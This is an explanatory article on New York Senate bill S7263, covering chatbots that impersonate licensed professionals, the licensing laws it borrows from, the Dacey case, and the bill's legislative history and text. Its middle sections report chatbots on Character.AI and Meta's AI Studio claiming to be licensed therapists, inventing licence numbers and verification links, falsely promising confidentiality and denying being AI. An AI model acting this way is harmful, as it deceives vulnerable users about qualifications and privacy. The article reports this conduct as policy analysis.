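# New York's bill on chatbots that impersonate licensed professionals (S7263)

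## The bill, its outcome and the licensing law behind it

S7263 is a New York State Senate bill that would hold chatbot operators legally responsible when their chatbots do something that state law reserves for licensed professionals, such as doctors and lawyers. Senator Kristen Gonzalez, a Democrat who chairs the Senate's Internet and Technology Committee, introduced it on 7 April 2025. A companion bill, A6545, is before the Assembly, and neither bill has become law.

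Gonzalez's committee approved S7263 by six votes to none on 25 February 2026, as StateScoop reported in *New York considers bill that would ban chatbots*. The committee passed eleven bills that day, according to the sponsor's press release, the New York State Senate's *AI Chatbot Ban for Minors Passes Internet & Technology Committee* (2026). LegiScan's *NY S07263* (2025) lists the later actions. On 4 March the bill reached third reading, the stage at which the full Senate may vote, and it stayed there for three months. On 26 May an amendment replaced the text with a narrower version, S7263-A, which covers only chatbots that impersonate professionals and would have the attorney general enforce it. On 5 June the bill went to the Rules Committee, where the Senate sends bills that have had no floor vote when its session ends. The New York State Senate's bill page, *Senate Bill S7263A* (2025),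 still listed it there in late November.

No Senate vote on S7263 is pending, and the wording that could have worked as a ban on chatbots giving medical or legal advice has been out of the bill since May. The common belief that the Senate is about to vote on such a ban comes from spring headlines such as PPC Land's *New York's chatbot liability bill reaches Senate floor, threatening AI providers*.

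A different chatbot bill from the same committee meeting, S9051-B, did become law. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 28 October 2026, as LaCasse reported in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*. It bars unsafe chatbot features for minors and takes effect on 1 January 2027.

### The crimes in the Education Law

New York's Education Law governs the licensing of many professions, from medicine to architecture, while its Judiciary Law covers lawyers. S7263 relies on these laws rather than creating a new code of conduct for chatbots. In the version the committee approved, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2025), the test is whether a chatbot's answer or action would break those laws "if taken by a natural person". The amended version uses the same hypothetical. The reach of both versions therefore depends on what an unlicensed person may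 do.

Section 6512 of New York's Education Law (*Unauthorized practice a crime*, New York State Senate, 2014) applies to anyone who, without authority, practises a licensed profession, offers to practise it, or "holds himself out as being able to practice" it. The offence is a class E felony, the state's lowest grade of felony. The same penalty covers people who practise while their licence is suspended, help an unlicensed person to practise, or deal in fraudulent diplomas or licences.

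Section 6513 makes it a class A misdemeanor, a crime less serious than a felony, to use a protected professional title without the right to it (New York State Senate, *Unauthorized use of a professional title a crime*, 2014). Knowingly helping three or more people to do this, or knowingly employing three or more who use such a title in their work, is a class E felony.

The state enforces the licensing law. Under the New York State Education Department's *Article 130 General Provisions Subarticle 4, Unauthorized Acts*, reports of violations go to the department, which investigates and passes substantiated cases to the attorney general for prosecution. The prosecutor has to prove only "a single prohibited act or a single holding out". The attorney general or the department can also ask a court for an injunction. Without going to court, the department can order a person to stop, impose civil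 penalties of up to $5,000 for each violation and order the return of money or property gained through the violation. Nothing in these sections lets a harmed patient sue the offender directly, so the February version of S7263 would have added private lawsuits to the scheme it borrowed from.

What counts as practising varies by profession. For medicine, the statutory definition is section 6521, in the New York State Senate's *Definition of practice of medicine* (2014), which covers anyone who diagnoses or treats a person's illness, injury or other physical problem, operates on it or prescribes something for it. The definition does not require payment or harm, and it applies whatever the speaker calls himself. Read literally, it is wide enough to cover a neighbour who looks at a swollen ankle and says it is sprained. It could also cover a chatbot that names the likely illness from a list of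 symptoms, once a court supposes that a person had done the same.

### Lawyers and the Judiciary Law

Article 15 of the Judiciary Law is the equivalent for lawyers, but its main prohibitions don't include a definition as compact as the one for medicine. Section 478, in the New York State Senate's *Practicing or appearing as attorney-at-law without being admitted and registered* (2014), forbids any natural person not admitted to the bar to appear for someone else in a court of record. It also forbids them to hold themselves out as entitled to practise law, or to use the title of lawyer, attorney or an equivalent "in any language" so as to give the impression of being a legal practitioner. Exceptions include law students under supervision and lawyers visiting from other states.

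Section 484, *None but attorneys to practice in the state* (New York State Senate, 2014), bars people who are not lawyers from taking money, directly or indirectly, for appearing in court or preparing deeds, mortgages, leases, wills and court pleadings. A person who drafts a will for a fee can break this rule without claiming to be a lawyer.

Breaking either section is ordinarily a misdemeanor under section 485 (New York State Senate, *Violation of certain preceding sections a misdemeanor*, 2014). Under section 485-a, it becomes a class E felony if the offender falsely claimed to be a lawyer, or to be able to provide services that only lawyers may provide, and caused a loss above $1,000 or other material damage through the impairment of a legal right (New York State Senate, *Violation of certain sections a class E felony*). By contrast, an unlicensed person who treats patients and one who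 only claims to be able to treat them face the same grade of felony under section 6512 of the Education Law, whether or not anyone is harmed.

Section 495, in Public.Law's *N.Y. Judiciary Law Section 495*, already covers the companies that run chatbots. It forbids a corporation to practise law, hold itself out as entitled to give legal advice, or render legal services "of any kind". The corporation faces a fine of up to $5,000, and officers or employees who take part commit a misdemeanor. Title insurers, prepaid legal plans and organisations that serve the poor are among the exceptions. Section 495 applies whether or not S7263 becomes law. However, the bill's test starts from a natural person, and its phrase about practising or appearing "without being admitted and registered" matches the heading of section 478, so a court applying the bill would probably begin with section 478.

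### Practising and holding out

The dispute over S7263 depends on the distinction between practising a profession and holding oneself out as a member of it. Section 6512 covers both in a single sentence. Practising means doing the work reserved for licence holders, and holding out means presenting oneself as licensed or entitled to do it. People usually do both at once, but either can occur alone. A mechanic who treats his neighbours' infections is practising medicine even if he tells them all that he is not a doctor. A man who puts up a sign calling himself a physician, but is caught before he sees any patients, has held himself out without practising.

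Unlicensed practice and holding out, or presenting oneself as licensed, occur separately more often with chatbots than with people. A general-purpose assistant may read a description of a rash, name a condition and suggest a drug without claiming a licence, which resembles unlicensed practice. It may also remind the user that it is not a doctor. A chatbot playing a therapist may state that it is a licensed psychologist but offer only sympathy, which resembles holding out. A law against impersonation would cover only the chatbot playing a therapist.

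In a statement on S7263 of 6 March 2026, *NY State Senator Kristen Gonzalez on her bill to address AI Chatbots*, Gonzalez (2026) wrote that New York already makes it illegal to practise certain professions without a licence and a crime to pretend to have one. She argued that the same standard should apply to chatbots that invent licences. Users could still ask a chatbot for general information and advice as long as it did not present itself as a licensed professional. She gave the example of someone who impersonates a doctor and whose advice makes a person ill. Existing law does not require such harm, because someone who claims to be a licensed professional even once can be convicted even if their advice was sound.

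Bloomberg Government's *New York's Bid to Ban AI Chatbot Legal Advice Has Serious Flaws* found no requirement of a false claim in the same text. The commentary was right about the wording. The February version referred to all of section 6512, including the part on practising, and did not limit the bill to chatbots that claimed a licence; only the bill's title mentioned impersonation. The amended text, the New York State Senate's later *An Act to amend the general business law* (2025), added that limit by requiring that the chatbot "impersonate an actual or fictitious practitioner".

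### General information and advice to one person

If the act of practising is enough to create liability, somebody has to decide when talk about law or medicine becomes practice. New York's leading case on this question for law concerns the book *How to Avoid Probate!* (probate is the court process for settling a dead person's estate). Norman Dacey, a Connecticut estate planner who was not a lawyer, prepared the legal forms in 1965 and published them as the book. It had about 55 pages of text and 310 pages of trusts, wills and deeds, with instructions for filling in the blanks, and it sold about 600,000 copies. The New York County Lawyers' Association asked a court to punish Dacey for practising law and to stop publication. The trial court fined him $250 for contempt and issued an injunction against him, his publisher and the booksellers.

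Dacey appealed and at first lost. Justice Eager (1967), in *New York Cnty. Lawyers' Ass'n v. Dacey*, wrote for a four-to-one majority in the Appellate Division, the state's middle court. In Eager's view, choosing the proper form and explaining how to complete it were lawyers' work, even though Dacey never met his readers. Eager wrote that it would be "senseless" to let a man sell to the public the kind of advice he could not lawfully sell to one customer. He also thought the book was plainly meant to get around a Connecticut court order that had already stopped Dacey from preparing wills and trusts for clients in person.

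Justice Stevens dissented in *New York County Lawyers' Ass'n v. Dacey*, arguing that the essential element of legal practice is "the representation and the advising of a particular person in a particular situation". In his view, a law professor's lecture is not practice, since it does not deal with anything a listener is about to do, and neither is a textbook, even if a reader finds the answer to a problem in it. Dacey's book was on sale to anybody and was not aimed at a particular customer. Stevens distinguished the Connecticut case because there Dacey had fitted the documents to each client's needs. He added that every earlier finding of unlawful practice had involved some employment, express or implied, and that people have a right to handle their own affairs and to risk doing it badly.

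On 29 December 1967, the New York Court of Appeals, the state's highest court, reversed the decision in *New York Lawyers' Assn. v. Dacey* and adopted Stevens's dissent. His distinction between general information and advice tailored to one person has been the starting point in New York since.

A chatbot can fall on either side of that line within a few minutes. When it explains what makes a will valid in New York, it does roughly what Dacey's book did. If the user then describes a house, two children and an estranged husband, and asks which clauses to sign, the reply concerns a particular person's situation and looks much more like Dacey's work in Connecticut. Yet Stevens also relied on a relation of confidence and trust between adviser and client, and a court in 1967 had no reason to consider whether a person can have one with a machine. Eager's worry about tailored advice sold on a mass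 scale fits a chatbot better than a printed book, but his opinion did not prevail.

*Dacey* concerns the practice of law. In medicine, the four verbs of section 6521 draw a similar line in practice, so listing the signs of appendicitis in an encyclopaedia is not diagnosis. *Dacey* also does not protect a false claim to a licence. Under section 478, a person who poses as a lawyer breaks the law however general the conversation stays. Gonzalez's assurance that "general information and advice" would remain lawful therefore confused two separate limits. *Dacey* separates general statements from tailored ones, whereas the assurance depended on whether the chatbot claimed a licence. Tailored advice from a chatbot that claims no licence meets the condition in the assurance but is not general under *Dacey*, and most of the argument in the spring of 2026 was about such advice.

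### How a New York bill moves

The New York Legislature has a 63-member Senate and a 150-member Assembly. A Senate bill goes first to a committee on its subject, which may report it to the full chamber, amend it or reject it. The terms first, second and third reading date from when a clerk read every bill aloud three times, as a New York State Senate brochure explains. They now refer to places on the chamber's calendar. Members must have the bill in its final form for three days before they vote, unless the governor sends a message of necessity and the chamber accepts it.

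Third reading makes a bill ready for a vote but does not guarantee one. According to the New York City Bar Association's *New York State Legislative Process*, a bill can remain at that stage indefinitely, and it comes up for a vote only after it moves to the Senate's active list. The sponsor can still amend it. Each amendment adds a letter to the bill's number, which is how S7263 became S7263-A.

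Both chambers must pass the same text, and twin bills such as S7263 and A6545 make that easier. Once one chamber has passed its version, the other can substitute that bill for its own and vote on it if the wording is identical. In the Assembly, bills that impose criminal or civil sanctions must also go before the Codes Committee, according to Speaker Heastie's *The Legislative Process and You* (2022).

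A bill that passes both chambers goes to the governor. During the session, the governor has ten days, not counting Sundays, to sign or veto it, and it becomes law if the governor does neither. After the Legislature's final adjournment for the year, the governor has thirty days, and not signing the bill in that time counts as a veto. Two-thirds of the members of each chamber can override a veto.

A legislative term begins in January of an odd-numbered year and has two sessions, each running from January to about June. A bill that fails to pass in the first session keeps its number and returns in the second, as S7263 did. It reached third reading in May 2025, went to the Rules Committee on 13 June without a floor vote and was back in Gonzalez's committee on 7 January 2026. Legislators can return to Albany for a special session, but the bill lapses unless both chambers pass it by the end of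 2026, when the term ends. If it lapses, Gonzalez would have to reintroduce it in January 2027 under a new number, which the New York City Bar Association says sponsors typically do.

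## 2024 to June 2025: false credentials and the first drafts

In December 2024 the American Psychological Association (APA), the country's largest association of psychologists, asked the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the federal consumer protection agency, to investigate chatbots that claimed to be mental health professionals. Its chief executive, Arthur Evans, presented the case to an FTC panel in February 2025. The New York Times covered the presentation on 24 February, according to Becker's Behavioral Health's *Psychologists sound alarm over AI ‘therapists’*. The sponsor's memo explaining S7263 quotes the Times on how chatbots "masquerading" as therapists could drive vulnerable people to harm themselves or others, as the law firm Perkins Coie's *New York Bill Would Create Private Right of Action Against Chatbot Proprietors* notes.

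### What the psychologists asked for

The news site Mashable reviewed the December letter for a report that appears in Creative Collaboration's *Certain AI chatbots may endanger teens, says American Psychological Association* (2025). Evans complained mainly that some chatbots on Character.AI, an app where users create fictional characters and chat with them, passed themselves off as human and as "qualified, licensed professionals". He thought that stopping this fell "squarely within the mission of the FTC", and pointed out that Texas could already use its laws against a person who made the same false claim. Harris (2025) reported that the letter also objected that such apps lacked clearance from the Food and Drug Administration, had no duties under the federal health privacy law and did not have to show that they were safe or effective.

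The APA relied on two lawsuits against Character.AI, both described in the Times report that The Salt Lake Tribune (2025) reprinted. Megan Garcia brought the first in Florida after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide in 2024. He had used companion chatbots for months, and Garcia said one had falsely claimed to have been a licensed therapist since 1999. In the second, the parents of J.F., a 17-year-old in Texas with autism, said he had turned violent when they limited his screen time. He had confided in the app's fictional psychologist, which replied that it was "like your entire childhood has been robbed from you" and asked whether he felt it was too late to get the time back.

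These were allegations in pending lawsuits, and neither case separates the effect of a false title from other causes. Garcia's suit also concerned a romantic and sexual relationship between her son and a chatbot. The reply to J.F. would have been bad advice whatever the character's profession. The cases do support the narrower point that chatbots were telling teenagers in distress that they were licensed.

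Evans told the Times that a human therapist who gave the chatbots' answers could have lost their licence or faced civil or criminal liability. S7263 rests on the same comparison. The APA's request was narrower. Vaile Wright, its senior director of health care innovation, told Mashable that the association did not oppose chatbots in general but wanted platforms to stop using legally protected terms such as "psychologist" and to verify users' ages. The first request, a rule against holding out, would not address Evans's other worry, that chatbots go along with a user's dangerous beliefs when a trained clinician would challenge them. Only a limit on the advice itself could do that, and the first draft of the New York bill contained one.

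Character.AI answered that every chat carried a disclaimer telling users to treat the model's output as fiction. It had also added a warning to characters with words such as "psychologist", "therapist" or "doctor" in their names. Meetali Jain, a lawyer in both lawsuits, replied that disclaimers are not enough when the conversation itself suggests otherwise. For *American Psychological Association Urges FTC to Investigate AI Chatbots*, Harrison Dupré tested a popular Character.AI "therapist" with more than a million logged chats. In a chat that carried the company's disclaimer, it claimed to be human and licensed, with a Harvard degree, and denied being an AI chatbot.

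The Times also reported on an experiment by S. Gabe Hatch, a clinical psychologist and AI entrepreneur in Utah. In it, 830 people compared comments by clinicians and by ChatGPT on fictional couples in therapy, and overall they rated ChatGPT's higher. Hatch argued that regulation should not hold back innovation while mental health providers are in such short supply, though he thought chatbots still needed human supervision to conduct therapy. Ratings of short written comments fall far short of showing that a chatbot can treat a patient, but they do suggest that a chatbot's answers can be good enough to make a false claim to be a therapist believable.

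The FTC declined to comment on its discussion with the APA. That same month it had penalised DoNotPay, a company that advertised "the world's first robot lawyer", and forbidden it to make the claim again. Character.AI differed in that the claims came from characters its users had set up, and the company's disclaimers contradicted them. Later in 2025 the FTC opened an inquiry into how seven AI companies limit psychological harm to children and teenagers, including how they develop and approve characters, according to *Human-AI Interactions and the Psychological Triad* (2025).

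### Invented licence numbers

More detailed evidence of false credentials appeared in the spring of 2025, after the first drafts of the bill were in print. It showed that the problem went beyond two lawsuits and one company.

In April, 404 Media's *Instagram's AI Chatbots Lie About Being Licensed Therapists* described weeks of conversations with therapist characters on AI Studio, a Meta product that lets Instagram users make their own chatbots. One character claimed to be a licensed psychologist with a doctorate, board certification and more than ten years' experience. It gave a licence number, LP94372, and offered to guide the reporter through checking it. Most of the therapist characters listed similar credentials when pressed, and all the credentials were made up.

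Four Democratic US senators wrote to Meta on 6 June to demand that it investigate, and said that their staff had reproduced many of the results. By then several characters were refusing to give licence numbers, according to 404 Media's *Senators Demand Meta Answer For AI Chatbots Posing as Licensed Therapists*. One said it had been practising on a provisional licence that had since expired. A "Mafia CEO" character, asked whether it was a licensed therapist, gave the same stock denial as the therapy characters, so Meta had probably attached a scripted reply to the phrase. But a therapist character that the reporter had made still sent its "license number" a few days later. Meta could evidently suppress some false claims quickly once it chose to, but it was harder to catch every wording.

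On 10 June the Consumer Federation of America and 21 other groups sent a complaint to the FTC and to the attorneys general and mental health licensing boards of every state. The complaint, *In re Unlicensed Practice of Medicine and Mental Health Provider Impersonation* (2025), reports the groups' tests of Character.AI and Meta AI Studio. Character.AI's most popular therapist chatbot, whose tagline was "I'm a licensed CBT therapist" (CBT is cognitive behavioural therapy), had logged 46 million interactions. It claimed two counselling credentials. When asked for a licence number, it falsely claimed that professional ethics forbade it to give one.

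The groups then made their own "Trauma therapist" on Character.AI and stated in its description that it was unlicensed. The character nevertheless told a tester that it held a North Carolina licence, number 5255. The state social work board's online register listed nobody under that number. On Character.AI, the person who creates a character writes its greeting and a short description, and the company's language model generates the rest of the conversation. Some false credentials begin with the creator. One character told the groups in its greeting that it had been "working in therapy since 1999", and *Is This Chatbot Safe and Evidence-Based?*, a journal article of May 2025, quotes the same words. But the North Carolina licence came from the model and contradicted the creator's description, so policing users' descriptions would not have prevented it.

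On Meta's platform, a therapist character claimed licences in Washington, New York and Maryland, and then in 33 other jurisdictions. It offered a "secure link" to verify them, but the page did not exist. Characters on both Meta's platform and Character.AI also promised confidentiality, although both companies' privacy policies allowed them to use the conversations for purposes such as developing products. The warnings were easy to miss. Meta's disappeared after the first few messages, and Character.AI's was also visible only at the start, in smaller type than the character's claim to a licence. Meta's terms barred users from soliciting professional advice, and Character.AI's barred content that sought to provide medical advice. But Character.AI kept emailing the testers on behalf of ten therapist characters after the testers had stopped using the site.

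The groups were campaigning for enforcement and chose which characters to test, so their results don't measure how common false claims were. In their test, ChatGPT, which OpenAI designed as a general assistant, did not claim a licence or promise confidentiality. A law against impersonation would therefore have applied mainly to role-play products such as Character.AI, while a law against unlicensed practice would also have covered ChatGPT. These cases all involved mental health, but the bill went on to cover law and many other professions, for which no comparable record of false licences existed in mid-2025.

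### Gonzalez's earlier bills and the 2025 budget

Gonzalez was working on chatbots before the APA wrote its letter, and her first concern was false information. In April 2024 reporters found that Meta's AI chatbot invented sexual harassment allegations against sitting New York lawmakers, and in one case made up an accuser's name. Gonzalez and Assembly Member Clyde Vanel responded with a bill requiring companies to warn users that a chatbot's output may be wrong, with penalties of up to $100,000, according to City & State (2024). LegiPlex's *Kristen Gonzalez 2023-2024 Regular Session* lists the Senate version, S9450, as introduced on 15 May 2024 and engrossed (passed by its first chamber) on 6 June.

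A day before S9450, Gonzalez had introduced a liability bill, the New York State Senate's *Senate Bill S9381* (2024). It applied to businesses and public bodies with more than twenty employees that used a chatbot in place of a human representative. If the chatbot gave a user materially misleading, incorrect, contradictory or harmful information, and the user lost money or suffered other demonstrable harm, the organisation could not disclaim liability. However, it could avoid liability by correcting the information and substantially curing the harm within thirty days of notice. The organisation also had to make sure that the chatbot's answers matched its formal policies and terms of service. The bill was aimed at cases such as a shop's chatbot promising a refund that the shop's returns policy ruled out.

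S9381 died in committee at the end of 2024, and Gonzalez replaced it on 27 February 2025 with S5668. The new bill kept the liability for false information, removed the twenty-employee threshold and added rules for companion chatbots, meaning those that simulate a relationship with the user. The New York State Senate's text includes "professional" and "therapeutic" relationships, so a character playing a therapist would have counted. The operator would have had to look for signs that a user was thinking of self-harm, suspend that user for at least 24 hours and display a crisis contact. Minors would have needed a parent's consent. An operator that ignored the rules on minors would have been strictly liable (liable without proof of fault) if its chatbot led a minor to self-harm. S5668 contained no rule about licences or professional titles.

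Parts of S5668 became law that spring through the state budget. Gonzalez (2025), in *Senator Kristen Gonzalez’s Leading Chatbot Liabilities Legislation Included in 25-26 State Budget*, credited the provisions to S5668 and S934, her renewed bill on AI warnings. Operators of companion chatbots must have a protocol that detects expressions of suicidal thoughts or self-harm and directs the user to crisis services. They must also remind users that the chatbot is not human, at least once a day and in conversations longer than three hours. The attorney general enforces both duties, and the penalties go to a suicide prevention fund. The rules are in Article 47 of the General Business Law and took effect on 5 November 2025, according to the Business Council of New York State's *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)*.

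Gonzalez's announcement did not explain why the budget omitted professional advice, but the origin of the provisions largely explains it. Neither parent bill dealt with licensed professions, and Gonzalez presented the new rules as a response to the risks of using chatbots for social interaction. The rules only partly cover the conduct the APA had complained about. A character that says it is a psychologist must now come with a reminder that it is not human, which undercuts the claim, but the operator can meet both duties without stopping the character from repeating the claim in its next message.

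### From a ban on advice to a list of professions

Assembly Member John Zaccaro introduced A6545 on 6 March 2025, ten days after the Times report. Much of its language came from Gonzalez's earlier bills, including the definition of a chatbot, the exclusion of developers who only license their technology to others, and the phrase "substantive response, information, or advice", which later caused a lot of trouble. In S9381, a similar phrase described what a customer-service chatbot does on a company's behalf, and liability depended on whether the information was misleading or harmful. A6545 used the phrase to describe what a chatbot must not provide, and dropped that condition.

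The New York State Senate's text of A6545 had two prohibitions. The first barred chatbots from doing anything that would be a crime under sections 6512 and 6513 of the Education Law if a person did it. The second barred them from "providing any medical or psychological advice". This second ban was not tied to the licensing law, and it had no exception for accurate advice, advice that an unlicensed friend could lawfully give, or a hospital chatbot supervised by the hospital's own doctors. A clinic's chatbot that told patients not to eat before surgery would have violated it. The draft left out lawyers and did not mention the Judiciary Law.

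Zaccaro amended the bill on 7 April. The New York State Senate's text of A6545-A drops the ban on medical and psychological advice, limits the reference to the Education Law to professions licensed under thirteen listed articles, and adds a clause on the unauthorized practice of law. The title changed from "licensed professionals" to "certain licensed professionals". The amendment also added a definition of artificial intelligence that excludes tools such as calculators and spellcheckers. Both drafts let an injured person sue for actual damages and prevented operators from escaping liability merely by telling users that they were talking to a machine. Character.AI had offered that defence in response to the APA's letter.

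The amendment changed less for medicine than the deletion suggests. A chatbot that diagnosed a user's rash would still have been covered because of section 6512. The amendment removed only advice that falls short of practice, such as general tips on sleeping better, from the bill's coverage. But it brought legal chatbots within the bill for the first time. The bill still covered more than chatbots that claim a licence, the kind the APA had asked the FTC to act on.

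Gonzalez introduced S7263 in the Senate on the same day with the same text. She was its only sponsor at first. The Assembly's March draft lists only Zaccaro, but twenty other members had joined him by the April draft, including Democrat Deborah Glick and Republicans David McDonough and Sam Pirozzolo. Open States' *A 6545* (2025) lists 28 sponsors.

A6545-A stayed in the Assembly's Committee on Consumer Affairs and Protection for the rest of 2025. In the Senate, Gonzalez's committee reported S7263 on 5 May, and the bill reached third reading on 7 May, according to Open States' *S 7263* (2025). S5668 had been at third reading since 17 March, according to Open States' *S 5668* (2025). Neither Senate bill got a floor vote, and on 13 June the Senate sent both to the Rules Committee.

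## February 2026: what the committee approved

S7263 returned to Gonzalez's committee in January 2026 with its text unchanged since April 2025. On 14 January, the New York State Bar Association's committee on artificial intelligence supported the bill in its *Memorandum in Support* (2026), speaking only for itself and not for the whole association. It also asked for a narrower approach to the professions and several wording changes. Gonzalez's committee approved the bill without any of these changes on 25 February, at its first meeting of the session.

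### The vote and the package

The New York State Senate's *Meeting Agenda* lists six ayes, no nays and one "ayewr", an aye with reservations, which the usual count of 6–0 leaves out. It doesn't show how each member voted. In June 2026, the committee's page, the New York State Senate's *Internet and Technology*, listed five Democrats (Gonzalez, Andrew Gounardes, Michelle Hinchey, Kevin Parker and Jeremy Zellner) and two Republicans (Daniel Stec and Mark Walczyk). If the same seven sat in February, at least one Republican voted for the bill without reservations.

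Gonzalez sponsored seven of the eleven bills the committee approved that day, according to the New York State Senate release. Two of hers, S7263 and S9051 (the bill on minors), were the only ones specifically about chatbots. Another would require notices on generative AI systems, and her other four concerned a chief AI officer for the state, telework by state employees, multifactor authentication and data security. Gounardes had two bills, one on labelling synthetic content and one on disclosing the data that companies use to train AI. The training-data bill passed by six votes to one. The last two bills, from Senators Sanders and Salazar, concerned facial recognition and biometric surveillance by the police.

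LegiScan shows the bill moving from its first report on 25 February to its second the next day. *Nationwide Wave Ahead* (2026), from the law firm Arnall Golden Gregory, and *New York’s Wrong State of Mind for AI*, by Londoño (2026), a critic of the bill, wrongly date the committee vote to 4 March. Another law firm, Dechert, correctly reports that the bill advanced to third reading that day. PPC Land took the bill's appearance on the calendar of 26 February as a sign that a full vote was imminent, though the bill had reached the same stage in May 2025 without getting one.

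### Chatbots and their proprietors

The bill would have added a section 390-f, "Liability for chatbot responses", to the General Business Law. It begins with three definitions.

An "artificial intelligence system" is a machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs, such as predictions, content or decisions, that can influence physical or virtual environments. The definition excludes software, such as calculators, spreadsheets, spam filters and spellcheckers, that is used mainly for basic processes and does not materially affect anyone's rights, safety or welfare. The New York State Bar Association committee wanted to delete the exclusion because it hardly changes what the bill covers. The bill regulates chatbots, and programs like spreadsheets are not chatbots.

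A "chatbot" is "an artificial intelligence system, software program, or technological application" that simulates human-like conversation through text messages or voice commands to provide information and services. Because of the word "or", a chatbot need not use AI. A program that picks its replies from a script would qualify if it held something like a conversation. The definition mentions only text and voice. The bar committee proposed adding images, gestures and any other means of communication, so that a company could not escape the bill by changing the interface. Without that change, the bill might not cover, for example, a symptom checker that has the user tap on a drawing of the body.

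A "proprietor" is any person, business, organisation, institution or government entity that "owns, operates or deploys" a chatbot used to interact with users. The term does not include "third-party developers that license their chatbot technology to a proprietor". If a dental clinic licenses a chatbot from a software company for its website, the proprietor is the clinic, not the software company. The clinic would be responsible for mistakes in a model it did not build and may not be able to inspect.

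The definition has no minimum size and no exemption for charities or public bodies. Gonzalez's 2024 bill, S9381, offered a grace period for correcting a harmful answer, but S7263 does not. S7263 also has no clause on territory, though PPC Land assumes it would apply to any company whose chatbot serves users in New York, wherever the company is based.

### The ban and its hypothetical person

Under subsection 2, a proprietor "shall not permit" a chatbot to give a "substantive response, information, or advice", or to take any action, that would be illegal in either of two ways "if taken by a natural person". It would be a crime under section 6512 or 6513 of the Education Law, which cover unlicensed practice and false titles, in relation to the listed professions, or it would violate the Judiciary Law's rules against practising or appearing as a lawyer without admission to the bar.

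The condition "if taken by a natural person" grammatically fits only the last item on the list, because people take actions but give advice. Read strictly, the bill would forbid a chatbot to give a substantive response about anything, including train times. Courts are unlikely to read it that way, and the law firms that analysed the bill all applied the condition to the whole list.

The hypothetical person must also be unlicensed, since a doctor commits no crime by diagnosing. The bill doesn't specify that person's other circumstances, which matters for chatbots that professionals supervise. Oliver Roberts, the law professor who wrote the Bloomberg Government commentary, objected that the bill treats a chatbot sold to the public the same as a tool a lawyer uses internally. Gonzalez said in her March statement that professionals could still consult AI in their work. The bill has no such exception,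 but the hypothetical probably leads to the same result. An unlicensed researcher who suggests a possible diagnosis to a doctor is not treating the patient, because the doctor decides.

The bill is harder to apply to patient portals. Arnall Golden Gregory points out that a chatbot in a hospital's portal may give a patient tailored information while licensed staff remain responsible for the patient's care. The chatbot's answer looks like unlicensed practice if the hypothetical person is a stranger who reads the patient's test results and explains what is wrong, but not if the person is a receptionist passing on what the doctor wrote. The bill provides no way to decide which comparison applies.

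A judge who looked to the sponsor for guidance would find conflicting statements. The bill's title refers to chatbots "impersonating" professionals. Gonzalez's release on the day of the vote described a ban on impersonating them and on giving substantive responses that harm the user, as if a chatbot had to do both to violate it. Her memo in support is much broader. Yolin (2026), in *New York Bill Would Create Liability for Chatbot Proprietors Offering Professional Advice*, quotes its aim that professional advice should come "only by human professionals". That aim would rule out a diagnosis from any chatbot, even one that doesn't claim to be a professional. Of the three statements, the memo's is the closest to the wording of the ban.

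### Which professions

The bill identifies professions only by the numbers of thirteen articles of the Education Law. The New York State Education Department's *Title VIII* shows which professions those articles govern:

| Article | Professions |
|---|---|
| 131 | Medicine |
| 133 | Dentistry, dental hygiene and certified dental assisting |
| 135 | Veterinary medicine and veterinary technology |
| 136 | Physical therapy and physical therapist assistants |
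| 137 | Pharmacy |
| 139 | Nursing |
| 141 | Podiatry |
| 143 | Optometry |
| 145 | Engineering, land surveying and geology |
| 147 | Architecture |
| 153 | Psychology |
| 154 | Social work |
| 163 | Mental health practitioners |

The bill covers law separately, through the Judiciary Law. Ten of the thirteen articles concern human health and one concerns animal health. The other two cover engineering and architecture. The bar committee doubted that one rule could suit such different fields, and would have preferred to start with those where the public's health, safety or constitutional rights are most directly at stake.

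The list omits many licensed professions, most conspicuously public accountancy. A chatbot that claims to be a certified public accountant and gets a user's taxes badly wrong would not violate the ban. Also missing are chiropractic, midwifery, acupuncture, massage therapy, occupational therapy, dietetics and nutrition, speech-language pathology, respiratory therapy, applied behaviour analysis, landscape architecture and interior design. Some of these omissions are odd in a bill prompted by concern about vulnerable users. The ban would not cover a chatbot that poses as a certified dietitian and puts a teenager with an eating disorder on a strict diet, unless a court treated the diet as medical treatment.

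The bill also covers some jobs but omits closely related ones. It cites Article 131, on medicine, but not Article 131-B, on physician assistants. A chatbot that falsely claimed to be a physician assistant but did nothing else might therefore fall outside the ban. If it went on to diagnose the user, the ban would apply, because diagnosis is part of medicine whatever title the chatbot claims.

Commentators on both sides misstated which professions the bill covered. Londoño included accountants, and the New York State Bar Association committee included interior design. Gonzalez wrote that the standard should apply to chatbots that invent "any license under NY law", but the text she was defending did not cover every license.

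### Disclaimers, damages and the notice

A proprietor could not escape liability "merely by notifying consumers" that they are dealing with a machine. The clause covers only that kind of notice and leaves statements such as "I am not a doctor" to the licensing law. Under that law, such a statement helps against an accusation of holding oneself out as a licensed professional, but not against one of unlicensed practice. PPC Land read the clause too broadly, as defeating disclaimers generally, including labels stating that the chatbot's output is not professional advice. The word "merely" could also allow an operator to avoid liability by doing more than posting a notice, for example by blocking certain answers or sending the user to a professional.

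Subsection 3 lets "a person" sue for actual damages, meaning compensation for a loss that the person can prove. If the proprietor violated the law wilfully, it must also pay the plaintiff's costs and reasonable legal fees. The bill sets no minimum award, whereas California's law on companion chatbots provides at least $1,000 per violation, according to Arnall Golden Gregory. In American courts each side normally pays its own lawyer, so a New Yorker who lost $400 by following a chatbot's advice would have little reason to sue unless the violation was wilful. In practice, proprietors would mainly face suits over serious injuries, lost homes and lost lawsuits. Perkins Coie describes private litigants as the main enforcers, and the bill gives no role to the attorney general or any agency.

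Subsection 4 requires a "clear, conspicuous and explicit" notice that the user is dealing with an AI chatbot. The notice must be in the language the chatbot is using, in a size the average viewer can read easily, and "no smaller than the largest font size of other text" on the website. If a hospital's home page shows its name in two-inch letters, the notice must be two inches high too. The bar committee called this font-size rule impracticable, warned that it could conflict with accessibility standards, and proposed keeping only the requirement that the notice be easy to read. The font-size rule also makes little sense for a chatbot on a telephone line, which has no text or website.

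The duty to give notice applies to all "proprietors utilizing chatbots", which makes it the broadest duty in the bill. Even a florist's chatbot that only takes orders would need the notice. Perkins Coie suggests that the notice is for chatbots whose answers the ban does not cover, but the text makes no such distinction. Arnall Golden Gregory adds that a person could sue over a missing notice as well as over forbidden advice. The wording allows this because the right to sue is not tied to subsection 2, but the plaintiff would need a loss caused by not knowing that the chatbot was a machine.

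The law would have taken effect on the ninetieth day after it was enacted, with no longer transition for chatbots already in use.

### What a plaintiff would have to prove

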